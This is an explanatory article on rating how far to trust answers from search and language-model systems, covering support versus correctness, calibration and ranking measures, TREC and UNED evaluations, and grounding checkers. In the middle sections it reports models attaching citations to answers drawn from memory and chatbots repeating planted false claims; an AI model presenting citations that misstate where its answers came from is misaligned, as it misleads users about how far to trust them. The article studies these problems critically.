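# How far to trust an answer: rating answers by their supporting text, and checking what language models claim

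## What does it mean to rate an answer by its supporting text?

A trust rating is a number or grade that expresses how likely an answer is to be correct, given a text offered in its support. It applies to a triple of question, answer and supporting text. Search engines that print a short answer above their links, chatbots that cite web pages and office assistants that answer from company documents all produce far more of these triples than people can check by hand. The practice of pairing answers with supporting texts is older than these products. In 1999 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency, opened a track for question-answering systems. Each system had to return an answer and the identifier of a document that supported it, according to TREC's *Question Answering Collections*.

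Suppose a system is asked "What was the nationality of Jacques Offenbach?" It answers "Germany" and offers a text about Offenbach, a city in the German state of Hesse. In UNED's *Answer Validation Exercise*, an evaluation campaign, programs had to accept or reject such triples of question, answer and supporting text. A program that counted shared words would rate this answer highly, since "Offenbach" and "Germany" both occur in the text, probably in the same sentence. But the text is about the city, so believing it gives a reader no more reason to call the composer German. The composer's father came from the city and took his surname from it, but that still leaves the son's nationality open. Jacques Offenbach grew up in Cologne, moved to Paris at 14 and later received French citizenship from Napoleon III, so the expected answer is "French".

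### Support, truth and correctness

A single rating of this triple mixes three questions. Does the text support the answer? Is the text true? Is the answer correct?

A text supports an answer when a reader who accepts the text should accept the answer too. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests this by putting "according to" and the name of the text in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. One example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. A paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 passes the test, although the listener has to calculate his age. Other cases also require background knowledge. Three running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support a total of 558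 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy only for someone who already knows which films make up the trilogy. Support therefore comes in degrees, and the definition allows for this by having the listener agree "with a chosen level of confidence". Rashkin and colleagues explicitly decline to judge whether the statement is true, which they write requires a separate measure of the quality of the source.

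An answer can be fully supported by its source and still be false. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald, gives an example. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place. A day later Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its search results, listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. The summary passes the "according to" test because the error is entirely in the blog post.

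A similar case from medicine is less clear-cut. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two unreviewed papers about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. Several chatbots went on to describe it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. At least one of the papers included a sentence saying that the whole paper was made up. A paragraph of symptoms from that paper supports the claim that the disease exists, but the whole paper does not, so an answer's rating can depend on how much of a document counts as the supporting text.

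An answer can also be correct but unsupported. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that receives a biographical text on Shakespeare mentioning only "Hamlet" and answers, correctly, that Shakespeare wrote "Romeo and Juliet". The reader cannot check this answer against the document, and a system that answers this way will make errors wherever its stored knowledge is wrong. The answer "French", given with the text about the city in Hesse, would be another example.

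A system can also misread a true text. When someone asked Google what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the AI Overview linked to the organisation's own website, which lists Ma as an inductee, but reported that there was no record of his induction. Better sources would not have prevented this error. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for questions about places, counts such errors separately from hallucinations, the usual name for plausible statements that a model has made up. If the supplied description records 79 restaurants and the model gives a different number, that is a reading error. If a false claim has no basis in the description, it is a hallucination. A system may be good at avoiding one kind of error and poor at avoiding the other.

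A correct answer must also address the question. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for companies, points out that a response can stay within its evidence and still fail, for instance by saying that evidence is missing when the question was answerable.

Evaluators have had to choose which of these properties to reward. At TREC, an answer was "unsupported" if it was right but readers could not tell that from the document. From 2000 the organisers published two scores, a strict one that counted unsupported answers as wrong and a lenient one that counted them as correct. In the same year TREC told its assessors to accept an answer that the document supported even if the document was wrong, so Germain's championship would have earned full marks. The rule makes sense for testing how well systems find and read documents, but a high score under it does not show how often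 the answers are true.

Averaging correctness and support into one score can give very different answers the same rating. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, score the usefulness of a passage as (a + e)/2, where a is 1 if the system's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and e, between 0 and 1, measures how far the passage supports the answer. A correct answer with no support gets 0.5, and so does a wrong answer with complete support. The tie does little harm in their work, because they use the score to train a small predictor and add a second training signal based on correctness alone. But a reader deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to distinguish the two cases.

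### Answers written by language models

Most of the answers that now need rating come from language models. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's probabilities fit the patterns in that writing. Many facts leave traces in the parameters, and a model that uses only these to answer is said to answer from memory. Such an answer comes without a supporting text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search first fetches documents that seem relevant, and the model then receives them with the question and can use them in writing its answer. This gives the answer a supporting text and lets the model use information that is newer than its training or private to a company.

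Support does not guarantee that the answer came from the documents. To test this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value, typically a date, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model now gave the false value, it had relied on the passages; if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. These rates depend on the size of the change. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved by more than a century. The four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers, so the presence of a citation did not indicate where an answer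 came from. The experiment also deliberately separates support from correctness. After the edit, a model that follows the passages gives a supported but false answer, while a model that answers from memory typically gives the right date and cites a passage that contradicts it.

The wording of an answer also does not reveal whether it is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to the difference between things that follow a pattern and things that do not. Spelling and grammar recur in every document, so a model rarely gets them wrong. A person's birthday cannot be worked out from other facts about that person, so a model that has seen it once or never has little basis for an answer. They derive a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model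 fresh from its first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The wrong dates will look just like right ones, because the form of a date is easy to learn. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, to give Kalai's own birthday as day and month, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, which were all in the requested format but wrong.

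Later training could in principle teach a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with even a small chance of being right then has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

Readers tend to mistake polish for knowledge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Longer explanations raised the estimates even when they were no more accurate. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, have long been superseded, but the finding is at least as much about readers as about models. Machine graders seem to have a similar weakness. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*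 (2026) describes an experiment in which true statements were inserted into the written reasoning accompanying an answer, breaking its flow. Nearly all the grading models then became more likely to mark the answer wrong.

### From support to a probability of being correct

A simple formula connects these ideas. Let s be the probability that the text supports the answer, r the probability that a supported answer is correct, and b the probability that an unsupported answer is correct. An answer either has support or lacks it, so it can be correct in two ways that exclude each other, and their probabilities add up:

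P(correct) = s·r + (1 − s)·b

Suppose that s = 0.9, r = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The supported route contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the unsupported route 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, for a total of 0.74. If a perfect reader removed all doubt about support, so that s = 1, the total would rise only to 0.8, because one supported answer in five is still wrong. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.95 while s stays at 0.9 brings the total to 0.875, so in this example a better source helps more than a better check of support.

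Treating a support score as the probability that an answer is correct amounts to setting r to 1 and b to 0. In the example, this gives a rating of 90% to answers that are correct 74% of the time, so the rating is badly calibrated. Ratings are well calibrated when they match results, so that about 80% of the answers rated 80% are correct.

r depends largely on the source, so a single average across encyclopaedias and personal blogs would be too low for encyclopaedias and too high for blogs. b depends on the system and the question, and for language models it is often well above zero. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information for a definite answer. When it did not, leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases. Much of this comes from memory and some from luck, since a blind guess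 at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. The range is only a rough guide to b. It counts declined questions as failures, which lowers the figure, and some texts labelled insufficient may have been sufficient, which would raise it.

The value of b hardly matters when support is strong. At s = 0.9, raising b from 0.2 to 0.5 moves the total from 0.74 to 0.77. At s = 0.1, the same change moves it from 0.26 to 0.53, which could well determine whether a system shows an answer or withholds it.

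Recent figures for Google's AI Overviews suggest that b can be higher still. Oumi, a company that builds tools for checking machine-written text, ran the analysis behind the New York Times report, using a standard set of factual questions. In early 2026 about 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. So 52% were correct without full support. The 9% that were incorrect may or may not have been fully supported, so overviews without full support made up between 52% and 61% of the total, and at least 85% of them (52 out of 61) were correct. By the same arithmetic, at least 81% of the fully supported overviews (39 out of 48) were correct. On these figures alone, full support might have made no difference to the chance of being correct.

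This is partly because Oumi measured the two properties on different things. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, but as fully supported only if every claim in it had support, so one unsupported detail could disqualify it even when the answer itself had a good source. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same mismatch in tests where the reference is a short answer. A response that adds a true detail absent from the reference is unfaithful to the reference but factually correct. The formula holds only if s, r and b all refer to the same statement. That is easy to arrange for "French" or "Germany", but an answer of several sentences may need a separate s for each claim.

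## How is a trust rating tested?

To test a trust rating, evaluators collect rated answers and check which are correct. The standard measures need only a rating between 0 and 1 and a verdict of correct or incorrect for each answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

The most common measure of calibration can give a better score to the less useful of two ratings. Suppose six of ten answers are correct. Rating A gives every answer 0.6. Rating B gives 0.9 to six answers, five of them correct, and 0.2 to the other four, one of them correct. A scores better on this measure, but B is more useful for deciding which answers to use, since A rates all ten the same.

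### Calibration error and the Brier score

Let C be the rating of a randomly chosen answer, and let Z be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The rating is perfectly calibrated if

P(Z = 1 | C = c) = c

for every value c that the rating takes. A meets this condition on the ten answers, because its only value is 0.6 and 60% of the answers are correct. B misses it slightly: of the answers it rates 0.9, 83% are correct, and of those it rates 0.2, 25% are.

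Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of such gaps. Ratings often take hundreds of different values, so evaluators usually sort the answers into bins, for instance ten bins of equal width. They compare the average rating in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and weight each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct in bin − average rating in bin|

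This gives 0.6 × |0.833 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.2| = 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 for B and 0 for A.

A calibration error of zero is easy to get, because calibration describes a whole population of answers. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) notes that a constant rating equal to the population's average is calibrated by definition. In Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, a label reading "91%" on every overview would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone find the wrong ones.

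The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the rating c and the outcome z:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²

A lower Brier score is better. Under A, each correct answer adds 0.4² = 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.6² = 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Under B, the wrong answer rated 0.9 adds 0.81 and the correct answer rated 0.2 adds 0.64, but the other eight add very little, and the average is 0.162. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that ECE lacks this property, because an uninformative constant rating can also achieve the lowest possible ECE.

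A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where B gains. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the share correct times the share wrong, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and no rating can change it. Reliability is the average squared gap between ratings and results. Resolution measures how far the share correct in each group of equally rated answers lies from the overall share. B has a reliability of 0.004 and a resolution of 0.082, so its score is 0.24 − 0.082 + 0.004 = 0.162. Both terms are zero for A, so its score is 0.24.

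Real ratings can show the same pattern. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared ratings of 842 answers from small open models, about 28% of which were correct. For one rating, the model chose among five labels from "certain" to "no idea". Another measured how far ten sampled answers agreed. The labels had a lower calibration error than the agreement rating (0.037 against 0.070), but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147) and half the resolution. After conversion to probabilities, the labels mostly stayed close to the overall share of correct answers, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task they never exceeded 0.5.

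### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A tie counts as half. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Under B, the correct answer has the higher rating in 15 pairs and the lower rating in one, and the other eight are ties, so AUROC is (15 + 4)/24 = 0.79. Under A, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

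AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose rating C halves every value of B, giving 0.45 and 0.1. The order doesn't change, so AUROC is still 0.79, but calibration error rises to 0.29 and the Brier score rises to 0.256, which is worse than A's. A reader who relies only on answers rated 75% or higher would accept six answers under B, five of them correct, and none under C.

How much calibration matters depends on who uses the rating. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether the ratings match how often answers are correct. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reply in effect that a system which only has to decide when to abstain needs correct answers ranked above wrong ones, whatever the numbers. An engineer with graded answers could set the threshold for C at 0.3 and get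 the same selection as from B, but someone who sees "45%" next to a single answer has no such data. An evaluation that reports only calibration or only ranking therefore leaves some users without the information they need. Developers rarely publish calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

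A rating that ignores the answer can still do well on both properties. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and rated every answer only by the difficulty of its question. This rating had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A trust rating could presumably do as well by reflecting only how hard the question is, without using the supporting text. One way to catch this is to compare the ratings of different answers to the same question. When Xia and colleagues did so with ten rating methods on eleven language models, most methods had trouble distinguishing answers with different meanings.

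### Error when the system may abstain

A system that may abstain shows an answer only if the answer's rating reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With B and a threshold of 0.5, the system answers six questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises coverage to 100% and selective risk to 40%. With A, any threshold lets the system answer either every question or none. If it instead chooses at random which questions to answer, it can expect 40% of its answers to be wrong at any coverage.

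Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the rating in one number. Luo and colleagues compute the area by sorting the answers from highest to lowest rating, finding the share of the first i answers that are wrong, and averaging this share over all i. The area is 0.40 for A and 0.23 for B, averaged over the possible orders of tied answers.

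| Rating | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Area under error-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B: 0.9 for six, 0.2 for four | 0.06 | 0.162 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| C: half of B | 0.29 | 0.256 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

Which point on the curve to choose depends on how serious an error is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score in which a correct answer gains 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ and abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct exceeds τ. At τ = 0.75, a system that shows only the answers B rates at 0.75 or higher scores (5 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75)/10 = 0.05 per question. Showing all ten answers would score −0.15 per question. With A or C, the system would show nothing and score 0.

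### The TREC 2002 test

Large-scale testing of this kind began at TREC in 2002. In the earlier TREC task, systems could return five answers to each question. *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) describes its replacement as a test of whether a system can recognise when it has found a correct answer. Each system received 500 questions and about a million news articles. It had to return exactly one response per question and sort the responses from most to least confident. A response was either an answer with a supporting document or "NIL", meaning that the articles contained no answer. An answer earned credit only if it was correct and exact and the document supported it.

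The confidence-weighted score is the average, over all ranks i, of the share correct among the first i responses:

score = (1/N) Σ (number correct in first i ranks)/i

Suppose a system answers four questions and gets three right. If the wrong answer comes third, the shares are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score is 0.85. If the wrong answer comes first, the shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score falls to 0.48. The score equals one minus the area under the error-coverage curve as Luo and colleagues compute it, so A would get 0.60 and B 0.77.

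How systems ranked their answers affected where they finished. Voorhees reports in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003) that a run named "exactanswer" finished ahead of one named "pris2002" despite having 19 fewer correct answers (54.2% against 58.0%). Nearly all systems used the type of question to help rank their answers, since some types are easier to answer than others. Apart from the top-scoring run, systems were poor at recognising the 46 questions that had no known answer in the articles.

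Xu, Licuanan and colleagues point out in *TREC2002 QA at BBN* that random ordering gives an expected score equal to the share of answers that are correct, so the difference between a system's score and that share shows what its confidence estimates contributed. Their basic system answered 18.6% of the questions correctly and scored 0.257. A perfect ordering of the same answers would have scored 0.498, so the system achieved about 23% of the possible gain over random ordering. Another version also searched the web, and based confidence on how often an answer appeared in Google's result summaries and whether the basic system had found the same answer in the news articles. It answered 28.4% correctly and scored 0.499 out of a possible 0.641, which means it achieved about 60% of the possible gain.

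Voorhees also tested whether the new score was stable enough to compare systems. Three assessors independently judged every response. They disagreed on 11.8% of the responses, but most responses were plainly wrong. When at least one assessor did not call a response wrong, they disagreed on about half. These disagreements had little effect on the ranking of the systems. Voorhees compared the rankings from each assessor's verdicts with the official ranking using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.930 for the confidence-weighted score and 0.945 for a plain count of correct answers. Voorhees treats values above 0.9 as acceptable.

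The confidence-weighted score is less stable because it depends heavily on the first few ranks. With 500 questions, the verdict on the first response is worth 0.0136, nearly seven times its weight in a plain count, and the last is worth 0.000004. The score also depends on which questions are chosen. Voorhees compared systems on separate sets of questions, extrapolated to sets of 500, and estimated that a lead of 0.05 would point to the wrong system about 8% of the time. The lead had to reach 0.07 to bring this below 5%, so several of the top ten runs were effectively tied.

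Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the area under the error-coverage curve gives too much weight to confident errors. With ten answers ranked by confidence, a wrong one in first place adds 0.29 to the area and a wrong one in last place only 0.01. They instead divide the number of errors among the displayed answers by the total number of questions, including those the system declined. The same two errors then add 0.10 and 0.01. This change substantially altered the ranking of confidence methods on five of the six data sets they tried.

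### The dispute over calibration error

Si, Zhao and colleagues make a broader criticism of ECE in *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022). They took a question-answering system that was right about 35% of the time on its main test and gave all its answers the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy on a separate set of questions. This constant rating had an ECE of 0.02, lower than that of any serious method they tested. They also object that overconfident and underconfident ratings can cancel out inside a bin.

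Their replacement, MacroCE, has no bins. It takes the average shortfall from 1 among correct answers and the average excess over 0 among wrong answers, and gives the two equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − c over correct answers + average of c over wrong answers)

Any constant rating gets 0.5, so A gains nothing from matching the share of answers that are correct. B gets ½ × (0.22 + 0.38) = 0.30. Because the correct answers as a group count as much as the wrong ones, a system that is nearly always right cannot get a good score just by being confident about everything.

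Si and colleagues also tested the measures on people. Twenty annotators, five in each of four conditions, judged whether the system's answers to 100 questions were correct. Those who saw ratings from the researchers' own method, which gives only 0 or 1, scored 0.58 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Those who saw ratings corrected by a standard method scored 0.54. The researchers' method also did better on MacroCE (0.32 against 0.43), but the standard correction did much better on ECE (0.05 against 0.33). The annotators' results are some evidence for MacroCE, although the groups were small and the task called for a yes-or-no verdict, which suits a yes-or-no rating.

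One weakness of MacroCE is that it rewards exaggeration. If we round B's ratings to 1 and 0, MacroCE improves from 0.30 to 0.21, even though one in six of the answers now rated as certain is wrong. ECE worsens from 0.06 to 0.20 and the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.20. If 60% of all answers are correct, a group with 65% correct would get its best MacroCE when rated 100%. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their measure pushes ratings towards a firm position, and that some applications need middling ratings to express real uncertainty.

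ECE does at least test whether the number can be taken literally, and it expresses the error in percentage points, which readers can understand. Si and colleagues also criticize ECE for changing when the system's accuracy changes, but this seems right for a test of literal meaning, because a rating of 90% becomes more accurate as the share of correct answers approaches 90%. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) reports both measures, partly because a single extreme error hardly changes ECE. Reporting ECE with AUROC or the Brier score would expose A without rewarding overstatement, so the flaw Si and colleagues found is mainly a reason not to report ECE alone.

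### Bins and the number of graded answers

Calibration error also depends on how the evaluator groups answers into bins. With all ten answers in one bin, B's average rating is 0.62 and the share correct is 0.60, so its error is 0.02 instead of 0.06. With a separate bin for each answer, the error is 0.28. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, a third rating, computed from the model's internal activity, had an error of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. The error of the rating from the five labels fell only from 0.037 to 0.033, so the gap between the two ratings shrank from 0.013 to 0.001.

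Wide bins can hide gaps, but narrow bins contain so few answers that chance creates gaps. These chance gaps do not cancel out across bins, because each counts as positive. Suppose a rating of 0.6 is exactly right in the long run and we grade ten answers at a time. The share correct will sometimes be 0.5 or 0.8, and the measured calibration error will average 0.12. The errors of 0 and 0.06 for A and B would mean very little if we had only ten answers as evidence.

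Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed this bias by simulating perfectly calibrated models with realistic confidence scores. With 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width, the standard calculation systematically gave substantial errors. Using bins with equal numbers of answers reduced the bias. More data also reduces it, but slowly. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a best number of bins that grows with the cube root of the number of answers, and a bound on the bias that shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times as many answers. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

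Testing a rating against one specific alternative takes fewer graded answers. Suppose a system rates a group of answers 99%, and we suspect that only 95% are correct. Among 100 of these answers, we should expect one error if the rating is right and five if our suspicion is right. But if 95% are correct, we will still find three or fewer errors about a quarter of the time, and if 99% are correct, we will find three or more about 8% of the time. By the binomial distribution, we need 181 graded answers to keep the risks of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the rating both below 5%, if we reject it whenever we find five or more errors. All 181 must come from the group rated 99%, so if only a tenth of the system's answers get that rating, we need to collect about 1,800.

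The calculation also assumes perfect grading. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatically graded outputs. The people agreed with the program on 195, and in the other five the program had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting. A grader that wrongly rejected 2.5% of outputs would make a system that is 99% correct look 96.5% correct. Grading more answers the same way would not remove this error.

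## How is it decided whether a text supports an answer?

From 2006 to 2008, UNED's Answer Validation Exercise had programs imitate the human assessors who graded question-answering systems. In 2008, a program gave each triple of question, answer and supporting text one of three labels and a confidence score between 0 and 1. "Rejected" meant that the answer was wrong or that the text held too little evidence for it. "Validated" meant that the answer was correct and supported. If a program accepted any answers to a question, it had to mark the best one as "selected".

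One way to decide is to turn the question and answer into a single statement and test whether the text supports, or "entails", it. In 2006 the organisers wrote a pattern for each question by hand, and a program filled in the answers. The pattern for "What is Atlantis" was "Atlantis is", followed by the answer. For the Offenbach question, the pattern might be "The nationality of Jacques Offenbach was". A program that tests the whole statement should reject the text about the city.

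Testing entailment still takes some understanding of language. In one of UNED's examples, the question is who Yasser Arafat was, and the answer is "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman". The text is a news sentence about President Clinton's appeal to "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman Yasser Arafat". A program has to infer from the title in front of the name that Arafat held the post, as readers do.

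Of the 1,055 answers in the 2008 English test set, the assessors judged only 79 correct and supported. They judged that 940 should be rejected and left 36 undecided, which the scoring excluded. A program that accepted everything would find all 79 good answers, but they would make up only 7.8% of the 1,019 it accepted. A program that rejected everything would match the assessors' judgments 92% of the time but find no good answers. UNED therefore scored programs on how well they found the good answers, using the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are good) and recall (the share of good answers that the program accepts). Accepting everything gives an F-measure of only 0.14. Nine groups submitted 24 runs in five languages that year, and the results gave some evidence that better validators could improve question-answering systems.

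### Rules for human judges

Any automatic test of support needs human judgements as a comparison, and people need rules for making those judgements. The "according to" test comes from a standard that Rashkin and colleagues call "attributable to identified sources". The standard applies only to statements that make sense by themselves, so an annotator must first use the conversation to expand "He was 25 years old" into "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

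The annotators first read the answer and the conversation before it, without the source, and said whether they could understand the whole answer. Hiding the source kept them strict, since people tend to forgive an unclear answer when the source fills in the gaps. They then read the source and said whether it supported all the information in the answer. An answer failed if it used misleading wording, left out important context or changed even a slight detail.

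This standard is hard to meet, even for people. When a program made 200 news summaries by copying sentences from the articles, 99.4% of the understandable ones passed. Only 54.1% of the highlights that journalists had written for such articles did. A journalist may well know things that the article leaves out, so a highlight that failed could still be true.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions with a word-for-word quote as evidence. Raters judged separately whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation.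 When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

Menick and colleagues also paired the same reference answers to the factual questions with different quotes, so any difference in the results came from the quotes. The answers passed both tests 83.5% of the time when the quote was a paragraph that a human annotator had chosen, 51.3% when it was the sentence whose wording best matched the question and answer, and 3.5% when it was a random sentence from the same article.

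Under GopherCite's rules, unlike those of Rashkin and colleagues, raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. The same answer and quote could therefore pass with one rater and fail with a better-informed one, so the score partly measures correctness. Some false claims with convincing quotes still passed.

### How a grounding checker works

A grounding checker takes a claim and a passage and returns a support score, usually between 0 and 1. A threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a verdict. The score is also the natural estimate of s in the formula for the probability that an answer is correct. The claim must make sense by itself, so another program may first have to replace pronouns and split a long answer into separate claims. A passage that is too long for the checker can be checked in pieces. Joren and colleagues, for example, used one model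 on pieces of 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words) and counted the text as adequate if any piece was.

The model that produces the score may be a specialist or a general-purpose language model. Developers train a specialist on many pairs of passages and claims, each labelled to show whether the passage supports the claim. MiniCheck, an influential checker from 2024, was trained on machine-made examples. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces the main public ranking of such checkers, a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters outperformed much larger general models of its time. A general model needs only an instruction, the passage and the claim, which is convenient, but it can be expensive because a long answer requires many checks. With GPT-4, checking a response could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

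*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares a specialist model, Jev, with a current general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the same 495 human-labelled claims. Jev is a commercial "decision model", which returns a choice and a probability but writes no text. Both models were told to use only the supplied evidence and to reject a claim if any materially important part was missing, contradicted, exaggerated or wrong about a number or date.

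They scored the two models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A checker that accepts every claim, or rejects every claim, scores 50%. Averaged over 11 data sets, Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. Astra accepted fewer of the unsupported claims, 14% against 23% for Jev. The published figures imply that it also accepted fewer of the supported claims, 73% against 82%. An office that wants to stop unsupported statements from reaching customers should probably prefer Astra.

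Jev provides a probability, which is another advantage for anyone building a trust rating, while Astra's provider does not release the probabilities behind its verdicts. Jev's score ranks claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but we can't take it literally. Of the claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, human annotators had marked 29% as supported.

Some checkers combine several models. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe one that their company sells. It breaks a claim into parts and asks two decision models closed questions about them. It starts from even odds that the claim has support and adjusts the odds after each reply, limiting how far any one reply can move them. Unless both models are confident that the text supports the claim, the system also uses a slower general model. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it. In a large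 test, the two decision models alone settled a fifth of the claims, which were much easier than the rest, and their verdict was right on 98.7% of these.

### How accurate the checkers are

That test was LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 human-labeled test claims from 11 data sets. Its main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the data sets. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck at 77.4%. By mid-November 2026, the best published score on the leaderboard was 79.5%, for the decision model nimble-v4-max, and GauntletScore had reached the same level. Hobbs and Hinson give their own score a margin of error of about one point either way, so the leading systems are effectively tied.

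| Data set | MiniCheck-7B | nimble-v4-max | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 65.5 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Wikipedia citations (WiCE) | 83.0 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 59.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| Retrieval-augmented answers (RAGTruth) | 84.0 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| Steps of reasoning (REVEAL) | 88.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Average of all 11 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 79.5 |

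Two points is a small gain for a period in which language models improved enormously, and the labels may be part of the reason. On ExpertQA, no leading system gets much above 60%, where guessing would give 50%. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on a sample of ExpertQA, which it calls underspecified, and the best AUROC was 0.62. If the labels depend on something that the supplied text doesn't contain, a better model will not score any higher.

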